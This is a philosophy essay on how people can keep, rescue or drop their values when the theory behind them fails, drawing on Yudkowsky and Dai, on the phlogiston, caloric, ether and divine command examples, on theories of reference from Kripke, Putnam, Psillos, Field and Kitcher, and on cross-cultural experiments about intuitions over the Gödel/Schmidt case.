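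Dai recommends keeping all apparent values until people understand better how to handle ontological crises. Someone who discards a value by mistake and lives without it for long enough may be unable to recover it. But keeping a mistaken value can also do permanent harm. In *Timeless Identity*, Yudkowsky argues that people who worry about whether a frozen and revived patient would be the same person turn down cryonics, the freezing of the dead for possible later revival. If cryonics works and their worry is unfounded, they die unnecessarily. Keeping a value for now is the cautious choice, but less clearly so when acting on it could be fatal.

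### Leaving values in the old model

Dai observes that most people keep their everyday model of the world and go on valuing the things in it, and turn to physics only when they need a better prediction. They therefore neither rescue their values nor give them up. For example, an anaesthetist uses pharmacology to work out how much of a drug will prevent pain during an operation. She does not need to know which patterns of particles are pain, because she wants to prevent the familiar thing that patients complain about.

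Dai calls this arrangement "rather clever". It weakens the pressure to choose between indifference and rescue, since an undecided person can live well for decades without choosing either. But the anaesthetist still needs some translation, because she relies on a rule that connects doses of a drug with the absence of pain. The rule covers only a narrow range of cases, and she can check it there against what patients tell her.

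The arrangement already works poorly where such checks are missing. Fish and fetuses cannot tell anyone whether they are in pain. A biologist can describe their nervous systems in detail, but someone who wants to prevent pain still has to decide whether what the biologist describes is pain.

The everyday model assumes that each person has one body and one future, so it would fail more seriously if people could copy minds. Suppose Anna lives in a democracy and makes a thousand copies of herself. If every copy has a vote, she can win a local election by copying herself. If they share one vote, ten years later a thousand people with different jobs, friends and opinions will have a single vote between them. Even if election officials could predict exactly what every copy would do, they still wouldn't know how many voters there are.

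Merged minds would create the opposite problem. If several people joined their minds so thoroughly that no clear boundary remained, there might be no definite number of people to count. Anyone who believed in treating people equally would have to decide what she had been counting. She could not wait for a better theory, because the officials would need an answer by election day.

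## Choosing between the original feeling and the theory built on it

The officials counting Anna's copies could first ask why people wanted equal votes. Most supporters of equality have a feeling, resentment when one person pushes everyone else around, and a rule they learned later: one person, one vote. In ordinary elections, the two lead to the same result. But if every copy of Anna counts as a person, the rule gives her a thousand votes, while her neighbours feel that she has cheated. Someone who wants to rescue a belief in equality has to decide whether to look for the nearest successor to the rule or to the feeling.

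Many values begin as a feeling, often in childhood and without words. People later form an explicit theory of what the feeling is about, or of what makes its object good. A discovery can discredit the theory and leave the feeling almost unchanged.

### The believer in caloric

Yudkowsky's article on Arbital separates the original feeling from the theory using the case of the believer in caloric who went looking for a substitute fluid. She first had good feelings about warmth, and only later concluded that a fluid made warmth good. Once she learns that the fluid doesn't exist, her only options seem to be finding a substitute or ceasing to care about warmth.

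Yudkowsky adds a third option, *rewinding*, which means dropping an explicit theory that rested on a factual mistake and returning to the feeling that came before it. The believer in caloric gives up her theory about the fluid and asks what her feeling for warm rooms and summers corresponds to in the new physics. It corresponds to molecular motion, as it does for people who never had a theory about caloric.

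The choice between the feeling and the theory can affect how a person acts. Chemists held that caloric could not be created or destroyed, so someone who valued it might have concluded that the world had a fixed amount of this good and that a fire only moved it around. Nothing in her original enjoyment of warmth implied this. If she rescued the theory by valuing some other quantity that physicists treat as conserved, she would keep the odd conclusion that fires add nothing of value, and she would no longer value the warmth of a room.

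Yudkowsky compares rewinding to retracing one's steps after being misled by bad reasoning. He justifies rewinding by asking what the person would want if she knew all the facts. *Normative extrapolated volition*, another account of this idea, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator when there is only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think he would have asked for it if he had known what was there.

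In the example, lemonade is a good guess if the friend was thirsty but a bad one if he was baking an orange cake. Rewinding likewise requires some idea of what the original feeling was for. This is easy with warmth, since people know what they like about a warm room. Other feelings are much vaguer, and a person who drops her theory may no longer have a clear account of what she wanted.

### Losing faith in a divine command

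Divine command theory, in its simplest form, holds that being good is the same thing as being wanted by God. Suppose a woman who has lived by this theory comes to believe there is no God. Yudkowsky says she can mourn a gap in the universe that nothing will fill, find the nearest thing to God and rebuild the theory around it, or rewind. He thinks all three are stable once a person has settled into one, but that someone still undecided will probably find rewinding the most appealing.

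The mourner's position is less stable than he suggests. Kahane (2018) points out in *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped* that if God is the source of all value, then nothing in a world without God is bad, including God's absence. A woman who despairs because nothing matters therefore has no reason, on her own theory, to think the lack of value is bad.

People can mourn God more coherently than that. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a lifelong critic of Christianity, wrote to a religious lover that he would always be "hungry for your God and blaspheming him". Kahane suggests that such a person thinks human lives lack some essential good, which is different from thinking they have no value. He also argues that God would not supply what is missing. This kind of grief is compatible with rewinding, since a former believer can miss the prospect of heaven and still hate cruelty.

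The nearest thing to God depends on which of God's features matter most. A strong government resembles God in power and a very learned adviser resembles God in knowledge, but a believer who obeyed God because God was perfectly good has no similar reason to obey either. A subtler rescue would have her do what God *would* want if God existed, and she then needs a way to find out what that is. If she relies on scripture, she keeps rules whose authority came from a being she no longer believes in. If she instead relies on her own sense of what a perfectly good being would want, she is already consulting the feelings that rewinding would return her to.

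Yudkowsky lays the groundwork for rewinding in *Changing Your Metaethics* (2008), where he separates the belief that killing is wrong from beliefs about what makes it wrong. He imagines a panel of theorists who all agree that killing is wrong but disagree about why, and who each insist that morality would collapse if their own explanation failed. He tells them that a person whose theory has failed can still drag a child off the train tracks, and that even a believer who acted on God's orders had decided for herself to obey them.

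One might object that she cannot keep the word "ought", because it belongs to the theory. The philosopher G.E.M. Anscombe argued in 1958 that the moral "ought" had come from belief in a divine lawgiver and no longer made real sense without one. Anscombe compared it to the notion of "criminal" surviving after criminal law had been abolished and forgotten. On this view, a thorough rewinding would remove much more than religious rules.

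Irwin (2023), in *The Philosophy and History of the Moral 'Ought'*, disputes the history. Aquinas and Suárez believed in divine law, but both distinguished what people ought to do from what a lawgiver requires. When many Christians said that people morally ought to obey God, they meant more than that God commands it. If Irwin is right, these believers had an "ought" that did not depend on divine command, and a person who loses her faith can keep using it. But his evidence comes from theologians, and some ordinary believers may have had no such idea.

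In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), Dai counts losing one's faith as at most a mild ontological crisis, because the former believer still believes in people and objects. One commenter described a believer for whom avoiding God's displeasure always outranks everything else. If she loses her faith, considerations that used to serve only as tie-breakers decide everything. Dai doubted that anyone is like this, because religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. That is a fair objection, but a person can break a rule and still organise much of her life around it.

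There is some evidence that religious belief and moral outlook are linked. *The amoral atheist*, a 2021 report on four studies, found that unbelievers were considerably less inclined than believers to endorse values that hold groups together, such as loyalty and respect for authority. The difference appeared in both the United States and Sweden, one of the most secular countries in the world. This could be because some values weaken when people lose their religious belief, or equally because people who never cared much for group loyalty are less likely to believe. The studies did not follow people as they lost their faith, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

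Even someone who wants to rewind may not fully succeed. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky describes Bob, who was raised a Christian and now rejects that influence on his moral views. When Bob thinks about abortion, his upbringing still affects how he weighs the considerations, but he takes the result for his own considered judgement. He can't detect this by asking himself what he feels, because his upbringing changed the feeling itself. Yudkowsky notes that he and the economist Robin Hanson seem to disagree about how much to trust Bob's account of his own morals.

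### Feelings with nothing behind them

Rewinding is possible only if there is an earlier stage to return to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who have obeyed a Hive Queen all their lives and feel, without any theory, that she knows everything and that her commands are right. One day an alien begins to suspect that she doesn't know everything. It resembles the believer in divine commands, except that deference to the Queen is built into its emotions and it has no older feeling to return to.

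The aliens therefore have to rescue the deference itself or give it up. They might decide that a command is valid if it comes from a Queen who knows a great deal, or try to build a Queen who knows as much as possible. Yudkowsky thinks in practice they would probably ask the Queen.

The aliens' feeling contains a factual mistake, just as divine command theory does. They can't rewind because of the feeling's history, so two agents with the same mistaken belief about the same authority could have good reason to respond differently to its loss.

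Human cases are harder to sort. Russell still longed for God although he rejected the theory, which suggests that for some people religious feeling is more than a product of religious doctrine. If awe or a readiness to obey is partly inborn in humans, a former believer who rewinds will find those feelings alongside sympathy and a dislike of cruelty. She will then have something like the aliens' problem with some of these feelings.

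### Alice's property

A theory can also run into trouble without any factual mistake. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who has an ordinary human sense of ownership and thinks that effort deserves reward. Her libertarian parents taught her, truthfully, that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. Over time she adopted the theory that ownership can pass only by consent, and that breaking this rule deprives people of their just rewards.

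Alice then realises that property consists of atoms. Even her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with a publicly owned atmosphere. She wonders whether anyone can own an atom. She could give up all her ideas about ownership and desert, or go back to her feelings about them and work out from scratch what to do with those feelings. She could also keep the whole theory and say she owns a changing number of carbon atoms, without worrying much about which ones.

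Keeping the theory looks reasonable here. Alice has learned what property is made of, but she never believed that individual atoms were marked as belonging to anyone, so the discovery contradicts none of her reasons. She can keep the whole theory and its internal connections, adding at most that breathing out does not transfer property. Divine command theory would need much larger changes, because the God it depends on is missing.

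This does not show that Alice's theory is correct. Her parents told her true facts, but they chose which ones, and parents with other politics would have chosen differently. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, the theory has also shaped the intuitions she uses to judge whether to keep it. The divine command believer has the same difficulty, since a lifetime of obedience may make the search for a substitute God feel natural. Without a factual mistake, there is one less reason to rewind, but all the ordinary reasons to argue with Alice about property remain.

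### Which theories to keep

Yudkowsky asks how a superintelligence should work out what a person would want if she knew more, but anyone who sorts through her own opinions after a discovery faces a similar choice. The most generous policy is to keep every explicit theory that can be carried over without an enormous stretch. A stricter policy is to also distrust theories that people reached by fragile reasoning, even if they could easily be carried over. The strictest is to keep only the feelings. Yudkowsky sets out considerations on each side but does not choose a policy.

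The generous policy better preserves continuity, since a rescue is meant to leave a person finding mostly the same things right. Alice might once have believed that property rights were a basic feature of the universe, so that her notion of "should" needed rescuing too. Correcting this belief gives her no reason to discard every theory she ever stated with the word "should". The generous policy also shows her more respect, because she would hardly feel helped by an adviser who threw out a theory she cherished when it had no factual flaw.

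People are very bad at building moral theories, which is a reason to favor the original feeling. Yudkowsky thinks that most current theories are incoherent, evil or both, and that people may often choose a principle for how strongly it supports their own group. Trying to keep all of these theories, for many people at once, might produce no consistent result. Respect for the person is also a weaker reason to keep her theory when it is cruel, because the people it would hurt deserve respect too.

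The strictest policy is to rewind whenever a theory's history contains a false belief. It avoids these theories but would also lose some of the best ones. People aren't born with the principle that all thinking beings should have rights. They arrived at it through a long history that included factual mistakes, if Yudkowsky is right that there is no God. Some believed that God had created all human souls equal and loved them equally, and Christian theology contributed to the rise of opposition to slavery. Under the strictest policy, people might therefore have to give up equal rights as well as caloric.

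Discussing evolution as the source of love, Yudkowsky's *Changing Your Metaethics* advises people to judge the product and not the source, because what caused a belief is separate from what justifies it. Applied to theories, this suggests asking whether a person still needs the false belief to justify what they value. Someone who once opposed slavery because they believed all souls were equal can now point to the suffering of slaves, and to the lack of any difference between people that could justify owning them. A believer in caloric has no other reason to care about the fluid. This test keeps equal rights and drops caloric, but it depends on honest reasoning, since people can usually invent a new reason to keep a theory they like.

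Relying on the original feeling also works better for one person than for a society. A commenter on the same essay pointed out that an adult may drop a religious explanation and keep the morality, while her children, who never had the explanation, see no reason to listen to her. Her feelings have been shaped by decades of moral training that her children haven't had. "The original feeling" could mean what she felt at forty, before she stopped believing the explanation, or what she felt at two, and only the feeling at forty is likely to include much concern for strangers.

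Yudkowsky suspects that the choice of policy may depend on results that nobody can yet compute. Starting again from feelings and true facts might produce selfish, rather angry people with little altruism left. Preserving explicit theories might produce a jumble of claims about who is going to Hell and why capitalism is bad. He considers letting one person look at both outcomes and reject whichever horrifies her. He also records the objection that the ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future that thought so little of a glorious death in battle.

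## Asking whether the old word still refers to anything

When philosophers of science dispute whether something like Newtonian mass exists, they often ask about *reference*, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. On this test, a concept survives if the old word picked out something that the new theory also includes, however many mistakes people made about it.

"Water" referred to something even when people were wrong about what water was. For centuries educated people thought it was an element, but the stuff they drank was H₂O, so their mistakes were about water. "Phlogiston" seems to refer to nothing, because no single substance leaves every burning body. Few people would dispute either conclusion, so the two words are a useful check on any general theory of how words refer.

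### Reference by description

On the description theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, the philosopher David Lewis applied this idea to words that scientists coin, which he defined using words that people already understood. "Phlogiston" would then mean something like "the substance that burning things give off, that metals contain, and that air can absorb only up to a limit". Nothing fits this description, so the word doesn't refer to anything.

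The same rule gives the wrong answer for water. If the description includes "is an element", nothing fits it, and the rule implies that anyone who asked for water in 1700 was asking for something that does not exist. Nearly every old theory contains some error, so under a strict description theory, nearly every old scientific word would refer to nothing.

Psillos (1999), in *Scientific Realism*, describes a more lenient version, in which a word refers to whatever satisfies most of the descriptions, with some counting more than others. "Water" then still refers to water as long as "quenches thirst" and "falls as rain" outweigh "is an element", but it is hard to justify that weighting except by the answer we already want.

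The philosopher Saul Kripke found a further problem with the description theory by thinking about people's names. The only thing many people believe about Christopher Columbus is that he was the first person to realise that the Earth is round. He wasn't, and whoever realised it first probably lived in ancient Greece. The theory implies that people who repeat the story are saying something true about that person, when they are plainly saying something false about Columbus. A word can therefore refer to someone who does not fit the description, even when someone else does.

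### Reference by causal history

Kripke's alternative is the causal-historical theory. A name begins with an act of naming, as when parents name a baby. Other people learn the name from the parents and pass it on. When someone uses the name centuries later, it refers to the person at the start of this chain, even if everything the speaker believes about that person is false.

Hilary Putnam extended the theory to words for substances. His *Meaning and Reference* (1973) questioned the traditional doctrine that a word's meaning is a concept. On his view, people attach the word "water" to samples, and it then refers to everything with the same inner nature as those samples, whether or not anyone knows what that nature is. He imagined a distant planet whose seas contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids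 apart, yet Putnam held that "water" on Earth already referred only to H₂O.

When nobody can point to a sample of something, as with electricity, its name refers to whatever causes certain effects. Benjamin Franklin used "electricity" for the cause of sparks and lightning, and André Ampère for the cause of currents and electromagnetism. They described this cause differently, but on Putnam's account they were talking about the same thing. This helps explain how later scientists could correct earlier ones without changing the subject.

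Unfortunately, the rule also makes it almost impossible for a word to fail to refer. Suppose that "phlogiston" refers to whatever helps cause combustion. Oxygen helps cause combustion, so "phlogiston" refers to oxygen, and the chemists who rejected Lavoisier's theory of oxygen were talking about oxygen all along. Psillos finds this far-fetched, and points out that such a word could fail to refer only if the phenomenon had no cause. By the same reasoning, villagers who used "witchcraft" for whatever was killing their cattle were referring to a cattle disease.

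Even the word "water" needs some description to settle what it refers to. Someone who points at a glass of water is also pointing at a liquid, a drink and a cold object, so pointing alone does not determine which kind she means. She also needs at least the idea that the sample has an inner structure that explains its behavior.

Psillos adds a dilemma for the causal theory. Suppose chemists discovered that the familiar samples were not H₂O. A defender of the theory could reply that "water" still refers to whatever has the familiar look and taste, but the theory appeals to inner structure because look and taste are too weak to define a kind. Or the defender could admit that a word can lose its referent when the description of the inner structure is wrong enough, but then descriptions help to determine reference after all.

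### Laudan's list of successful theories

Much of the interest in these theories comes from a dispute over *scientific realism*, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true and that most of the things they describe exist. Realists argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with a list of a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms, by present standards, referred to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, phlogiston, caloric and the optical ether, which physicists thought carried light waves.

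The ether is his best case. Siméon Poisson objected that Augustin Fresnel's ether theory implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. James Clerk Maxwell said that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

Laudan also gives examples of unsuccessful theories whose terms did refer. Eighteenth-century chemists had an atomic theory, and atoms exist, but the theory did so badly that most of them gave it up. Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting continents was unsuccessful for about thirty years. A theory's success is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for its terms to refer.

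Laudan chose his cases himself, so his list can't be used to estimate how often successful theories fail to refer. Some of the theories on it were also much less successful than others. Humoral medicine, for example, never predicted anything as surprising as the bright spot. But a realist still has to account for the ether.

Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg replied, in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982), that a theory might be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer. They also argued that "ether" did refer, to what physicists now call the electromagnetic field, because the field does the job physicists had given the ether.

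Laudan objected that the second reply makes it too easy for a term to refer to something. Aristotle explained falling by an object's natural place, Newton by a force acting at a distance, and Einstein by the curvature of spacetime. If explaining the same phenomenon were enough, all three would have been referring to the same thing, and we would learn only that falling has a cause. Laudan said Hardin and Rosenberg had confused a shared set of problems with a shared account of what exists.

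### A mixed theory

Psillos agrees with Hardin and Rosenberg that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, but he also accepts Laudan's objection to their argument. His own theory combines causes and descriptions. When scientists introduce a term for an unseen thing, they have some idea of the properties it must have to produce the effects they want to explain. Psillos calls this the term's *core causal description*, and he uses it in two rules:

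1. A term refers to a thing if and only if the thing satisfies the term's core causal description.
2. An old term and a new one refer to the same thing if and only if their referents play the same causal role and the new term's core description takes over the essential properties in the old one.

Physicists knew that light travels at a finite speed, so they posited the ether to carry it from place to place and hold its energy on the way. The electromagnetic field does both. Some physicists also modelled the ether as an elastic solid, but Psillos leaves these models out of the core description because the ether could have carried light without being an elastic solid.

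The mixed theory also gives the expected answers for the other two words. The core description of phlogiston includes its release during burning, and nothing fits that description, so the word refers to nothing. "Water" refers to H₂O because the properties people associate with water, such as its boiling point, come from its molecular structure. Also believing that water is an element doesn't stop the word from referring to H₂O, since water would boil and quench thirst just as well if that belief were false.

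These results depend on which descriptions go into the core. Psillos's test for including a description is whether the thing could still play its causal role if that description were false. The test is reasonable, but people can apply it differently. Many nineteenth-century physicists could not conceive of a wave without a material to travel through. If being material belongs in the core, then "ether", like "phlogiston", refers to nothing.

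The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) argues that Hardin and Rosenberg, Psillos and several other realists win only Pyrrhic victories with their replies. One reason to agree is that a theory's core is much easier to identify once we know which parts survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* considers whether some parts of theories are more likely to survive than others. A realist who can identify those parts only in hindsight has little reason to be confident in any particular part of a current theory.

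Hindsight matters less to someone rescuing a value, because she makes her choice after the discovery. But she may want a particular answer, and her choice of what to include in the core can produce it. She can include only what survived if she hopes to keep her old value, or add what did not if she hopes to be rid of it.

### Newton's two masses

Each word discussed so far refers either to one thing or to nothing. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" does neither.

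Relativity has two quantities that resemble Newtonian mass. A body's *rest mass*, m₀, is the same for every observer. Its *relativistic mass*, M, increases with its speed v:

M = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For a one-kilogram body moving at 30 kilometres a second, about the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two differ by roughly five millionths of a gram. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the rest mass is still one kilogram but the relativistic mass is 1.25 kilograms.

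Newton had no reason to distinguish the two, so which one did he mean? The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that Newton's concepts had no place in relativity. In a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, he says that the equations physicists derive from Einstein's theory for low speeds look like Newton's laws but are not. Field's answer is less drastic. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and that we should then say it *partially refers* to both.

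We can assess a sentence about mass from Newton or his followers by reading "mass" first as rest mass and then as relativistic mass. The sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false if it is true on one and false on the other.

| Newtonian sentence | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of two bodies moving at the same velocity, the one with more mass has more momentum | True | True | True |
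| Momentum equals mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False | Neither |
| Force always equals mass times acceleration | False | False | False |

The physicist Matt Strassler warns against treating relativity as Newton's physics with relativistic mass substituted for ordinary mass. The momentum formula stays true after the substitution, but the force formula holds only for some directions of the force. This is why the last sentence in the table is false on both readings.

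The method can also show that a theory is false even when some of its central claims are not false. Newtonians believed both that momentum equals mass times velocity and that mass does not depend on speed. Neither claim is false by Field's rule, but no single reading of "mass" makes both true, so the combined claim is false.

Field's approach explains how Newton could be right about so much without requiring us to pretend that he had one of Einstein's quantities in mind. It works well here because relativity supplies exactly two candidates, each with a precise definition. To treat "fairness" the same way, we would first need a list of the things it might partially refer to, and people would disagree about the list.

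### Different uses of the same word

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that a word can refer to different things on different occasions, even when the same person uses it. His main example is the chemist Joseph Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air".

Priestley heated a red powder, now known as mercury oxide, and obtained mercury and a gas. He believed that the powder had turned into metal by taking phlogiston from the air, so he called the remaining gas "dephlogisticated air". If there is no phlogiston, no air has ever had it removed, and the term seems to refer to nothing. But the gas Priestley had obtained was real, and it was oxygen. He found that mice thrived in it, and when he breathed it himself, he reported that his chest felt light and easy for some time afterwards.

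Kitcher solves this by asking which earlier event best explains a particular use of the word. When Priestley inferred from his theory that a gas must be poor in phlogiston, his use of "dephlogisticated air" went back to the chemist Georg Stahl's original definition of phlogiston, so it referred to nothing. When he described the mice, his use went back to the gas in his laboratory, so it referred to oxygen. Kitcher uses the term *reference potential* for the set of events that can explain a community's uses of a word.

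According to Kitcher, "phlogiston" refers to hydrogen in some uses and to nothing in others. Priestley and another chemist, Richard Kirwan, believed for a time that phlogiston was the inflammable gas they obtained from metals and acid. When they recorded the properties of this gas under the name "phlogiston", they were describing hydrogen. The bare causal theory would instead make the word refer to oxygen.

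Kitcher chooses between possible explanations by assuming that the speaker's beliefs and desires were connected to each other and to the world much as ours are. This lets us make sense of Priestley's observations without treating his theory as true. The method is less clear when someone says in the same remark that dephlogisticated air is good for mice and that it lacks phlogiston. Kitcher accepts that the evidence will sometimes leave a few possible referents and no way to choose among them.

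Bishop (2003), in *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, doubts that showing an old word still refers can help realism. He imagines believing that light consists of Gremlins, conscious beings that are also responsible for beer production in Ecuador. If he asks someone to draw the shade because the Gremlins are hurting his eyes, we can reasonably take him to be referring to light, but it does not follow that Gremlins exist.

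According to Bishop, saying that a word refers can mean either that the thing exists as the theory describes it or that we can interpret the speaker as talking about something real. Kitcher shows that "dephlogisticated air" sometimes refers in the second sense, but neither he nor any other realist claims that air without phlogiston exists. This weakens the original test of a concept's survival, because a word can pick out something the new theory recognises even though the concept behind it is badly wrong.

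### What the theories imply for an agent's values

Suppose a nurse in 1780 wants as little phlogiston as possible in her ward's air because chemists have told her that air full of phlogiston suffocates people. She then learns that the phlogiston theory is false and decides to keep valuing or avoiding whatever her words referred to.

On the description theory and on Psillos's mixed theory, "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Her ward already contains none, so she doesn't have to do anything to fulfill her wish, although the air still goes stale when she shuts the windows. On the bare causal theory, "phlogiston" refers to oxygen, so she should remove as much oxygen from the ward as she can, which would kill her patients.

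She can get better advice from Kitcher's approach, depending on how her desire arose. If she saw a patient breathe more easily in Priestley's gas and asked for more "dephlogisticated air", she was asking for oxygen and should go on supplying it. If she had only read about the gas in a book of phlogiston theory, the same request might refer to nothing, so two nurses who used the same words could have different things to value.

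Under a strict description theory, someone who revered the ether would have to give it up, since nothing has all the properties that physicists ascribed to it. He could go on revering it under Psillos's mixed theory, but under the name of the electromagnetic field. That might satisfy him if he had loved the ether for carrying starlight, but less so if he had loved the thought of a material substance filling all of space.

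Field's analysis can leave an agent without an answer about what to value. Suppose a collector wants to own as much mass as possible. For anything on her shelves, rest mass and relativistic mass agree to within a tiny fraction of a gram. Then an engineer offers to keep a one-kilogram lump circling in a machine at 60 per cent of the speed of light. The collector would gain a quarter of a kilogram of relativistic mass but no rest mass, and there is no fact about which of the two she always wanted. She must choose one or find a way to value both.

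All these theories except the strict description theory agree about water, so a person who valued water before chemists discovered its structure can keep valuing it. They disagree when a concept was wrong about something important, and a person rescuing a value would then have to know which theory of reference to trust. The nurse would reject the causal theory as a guide as soon as she saw how following it affected her patients, whatever philosophers had concluded about the word "phlogiston".

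## Deciding how much reference should count

Someone who knew exactly what every old word referred to would still need a reason to let that decide what she values. One argument supplies a reason:

1. The old word "X" referred to Y.
2. The agent valued whatever "X" referred to.
3. So the agent valued Y all along, and should go on valuing it.

The argument works well for water, which people can go on valuing as H₂O.

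It could also be very useful in ethics. Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009) explain in *Against Arguments from Reference* that Robert Adams and Richard Boyd extended the causal theory of reference from scientific words to moral ones. Boyd suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, because these have guided people's use of the word. If he is right, a person who stops believing in a basic property of goodness may find that she has valued the satisfaction of human needs all along.

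### Valuing a thing and valuing it under a description

Kripke's best-known case about names shows how the argument can fail even when nobody disputes the reference. The logician Kurt Gödel is famous for proving the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man, Schmidt, really proved it and that Gödel took credit for his manuscript. Most philosophers agree with Kripke that the name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, not Schmidt.

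Suppose a student admires Gödel, knowing only that he proved the theorem, and Gödel's wife loves him. Both women use the same name for the same man. When they learn that he stole the proof from Schmidt, the student should transfer her admiration to Schmidt, because she valued whoever proved the theorem and took that person to be Gödel. The wife may be furious, but nobody would expect her to transfer her love to Schmidt, because she valued the man himself.

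Many values are a mixture of attachments. A man who treasures a watch because he thinks his grandfather carried it may learn that it came from a flea market and that a cousin has the real one. He will probably want the cousin's watch. But after wearing his own for thirty years, he may not want to part with it either.

People can sort out such cases without a theory of reference by asking which they would want if the word referred to one thing and the description fit another. For example, a thirsty visitor to Putnam's distant planet would have no complaint if the liquid there quenched her thirst. She values water for what it does, so it wouldn't matter to her that, on his theory, "water" doesn't refer to this liquid.

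A defender of the argument could reword it to say that the student valued what "the person who proved the theorem" refers to, and that phrase does refer to Schmidt. This repair works, but only because the defender already knew what the student valued and chose the phrase to match.

### The missing step

Philosophers often begin with a theory of reference, use it to show that some word does or doesn't refer, and then draw a conclusion about what exists or which statements are true. In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich (1998) argue that the last step always lacks support.

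Their main example is the dispute about whether beliefs exist. Paul Churchland and other eliminativists think that everyday talk about beliefs amounts to a badly mistaken theory of human behaviour. On a description theory of reference, the word "belief" then refers to nothing, so eliminativists conclude that there are no beliefs. William Lycan agrees that the everyday theory may be badly mistaken, but he leans towards the causal theory of reference. He concludes that there are beliefs, because he expects "belief" to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if that state has few of the features people think beliefs have.

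Both sides rely on the linking principle that something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it. Bishop and Stich accept this principle, which is hard to deny, but ask which relation between words and things makes it true. The eliminativists' relation and Lycan's pick out different things, so at most one of them can make it true, and neither side has argued that its own does. A philosopher who says the principle is true by definition must still show that the relation he describes is reference, and one who says it is not true by definition must show that it is true.

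Kitcher's account of Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" has the same gap, and he suggested a defence based on the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there must be another planet, then worked out where it would appear and how bright it would be. Johann Galle found Neptune on the evening he received the prediction. Philosophers might likewise infer what a word refers to from facts about its speaker, then infer which of the speaker's statements are true. Bishop and Stich answer that the astronomers could rely on extraordinarily well-confirmed physics at each step, but philosophers have no comparable theory of reference.

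The gap may be narrower than they suggest. When Kripke judges that "Gödel" refers to the thief, he also judges that the thief is Gödel. A theory of reference that fits many such judgements therefore has some claim to satisfy the linking principle.

The argument about values needs a second link, from a word's reference to its user's values. One could test this link by comparing what a theory of reference picks out with what people turn out to care about. The two do not agree in every clear case. The student and the wife use one name for one man, but they value different things after the discovery, so no theory of what the name refers to can predict both. If reference and values agreed in every clear case, a theory of reference might be a useful guide in unclear ones.

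Some philosophers, called deflationists, think there is nothing more to say about reference than truisms such as "'belief' refers to beliefs". They can accept the linking principle without further argument. But they have to decide whether there are beliefs before they can tell whether "belief" refers to anything, so they can't use reference to make that decision.

Stich was criticising a kind of argument he had once used. In 1983 he had argued against the existence of beliefs, relying on a description theory of reference. Lycan pointed out that the conclusion would not follow on a causal theory. Stich tried to work out which theory was right, came to think that even the right one would not settle whether beliefs exist, and gave up the argument.

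The philosopher Frank Jackson defends a larger role for meaning. He holds that nobody can work out whether beliefs exist without knowing what would count as a belief, and that people's judgements about possible cases reveal this. He compares the inquirer to a bounty hunter, who is looking for a person and not a wanted poster, but will not get far without studying the poster.

Jackson is right that we can't answer a question without understanding its words. But if the handbill shows one man's face above another man's name, studying it further won't help, and the hunter should ask the sheriff which of the two robbed the bank. A person is in much the same position when parts of her old concept turn out to fit different things. She needs to know why she wanted the thing, and she may not be able to learn that from the word.

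### What people say about Gödel and Schmidt

Jackson and Kripke both rely on judgements about cases, and many philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would share theirs. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, tested this assumption on 31 Western students at Rutgers University in the United States and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. The students read, in English, about John, who has heard nothing of Gödel except that he proved the theorem. They then said whether John uses the name to talk about the person who really proved it or the person who stole it. Among the Western students, 58 per cent gave Kripke's answer, the thief, compared with only 29 per cent of the Chinese students.

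The researchers had predicted this difference because psychologists had found that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes. But the two groups did not differ on another of Kripke's cases, in which the description attached to a name fits nobody.

Sytsma and Livengood (2010), in *A New Perspective Concerning Experiments on Semantic Intuitions*, objected that the question was ambiguous. John doesn't know about the theft, so he would say he is talking about the person who proved the theorem. Students who answered from his point of view might have chosen that option even if they agreed with Kripke. In a follow-up, *Reference in the Land of the Rising Sun*, Sytsma, Livengood and colleagues (2014) gave each of nearly 600 Americans one of four wordings. Roughly a third gave Kripke's answer when asked whom John *thinks* he is talking about, and roughly two thirds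 did when the wording made clear that the question was whom he is actually talking about. Among 221 Japanese students, the wording made little difference, and most rejected Kripke's answer with every wording. The ambiguity therefore affected the Americans' answers but did not explain the difference between the groups.

The use of English in Hong Kong did not explain the difference either. In *Semantic intuitions*, Machery, Deutsch and colleagues (2010) gave 71 students there a Chinese translation of the story. Kripke's answer was chosen by 39 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent of 82 Americans who read it in English. *What is in a name* (2018) found a difference between American and Chinese children as young as seven.

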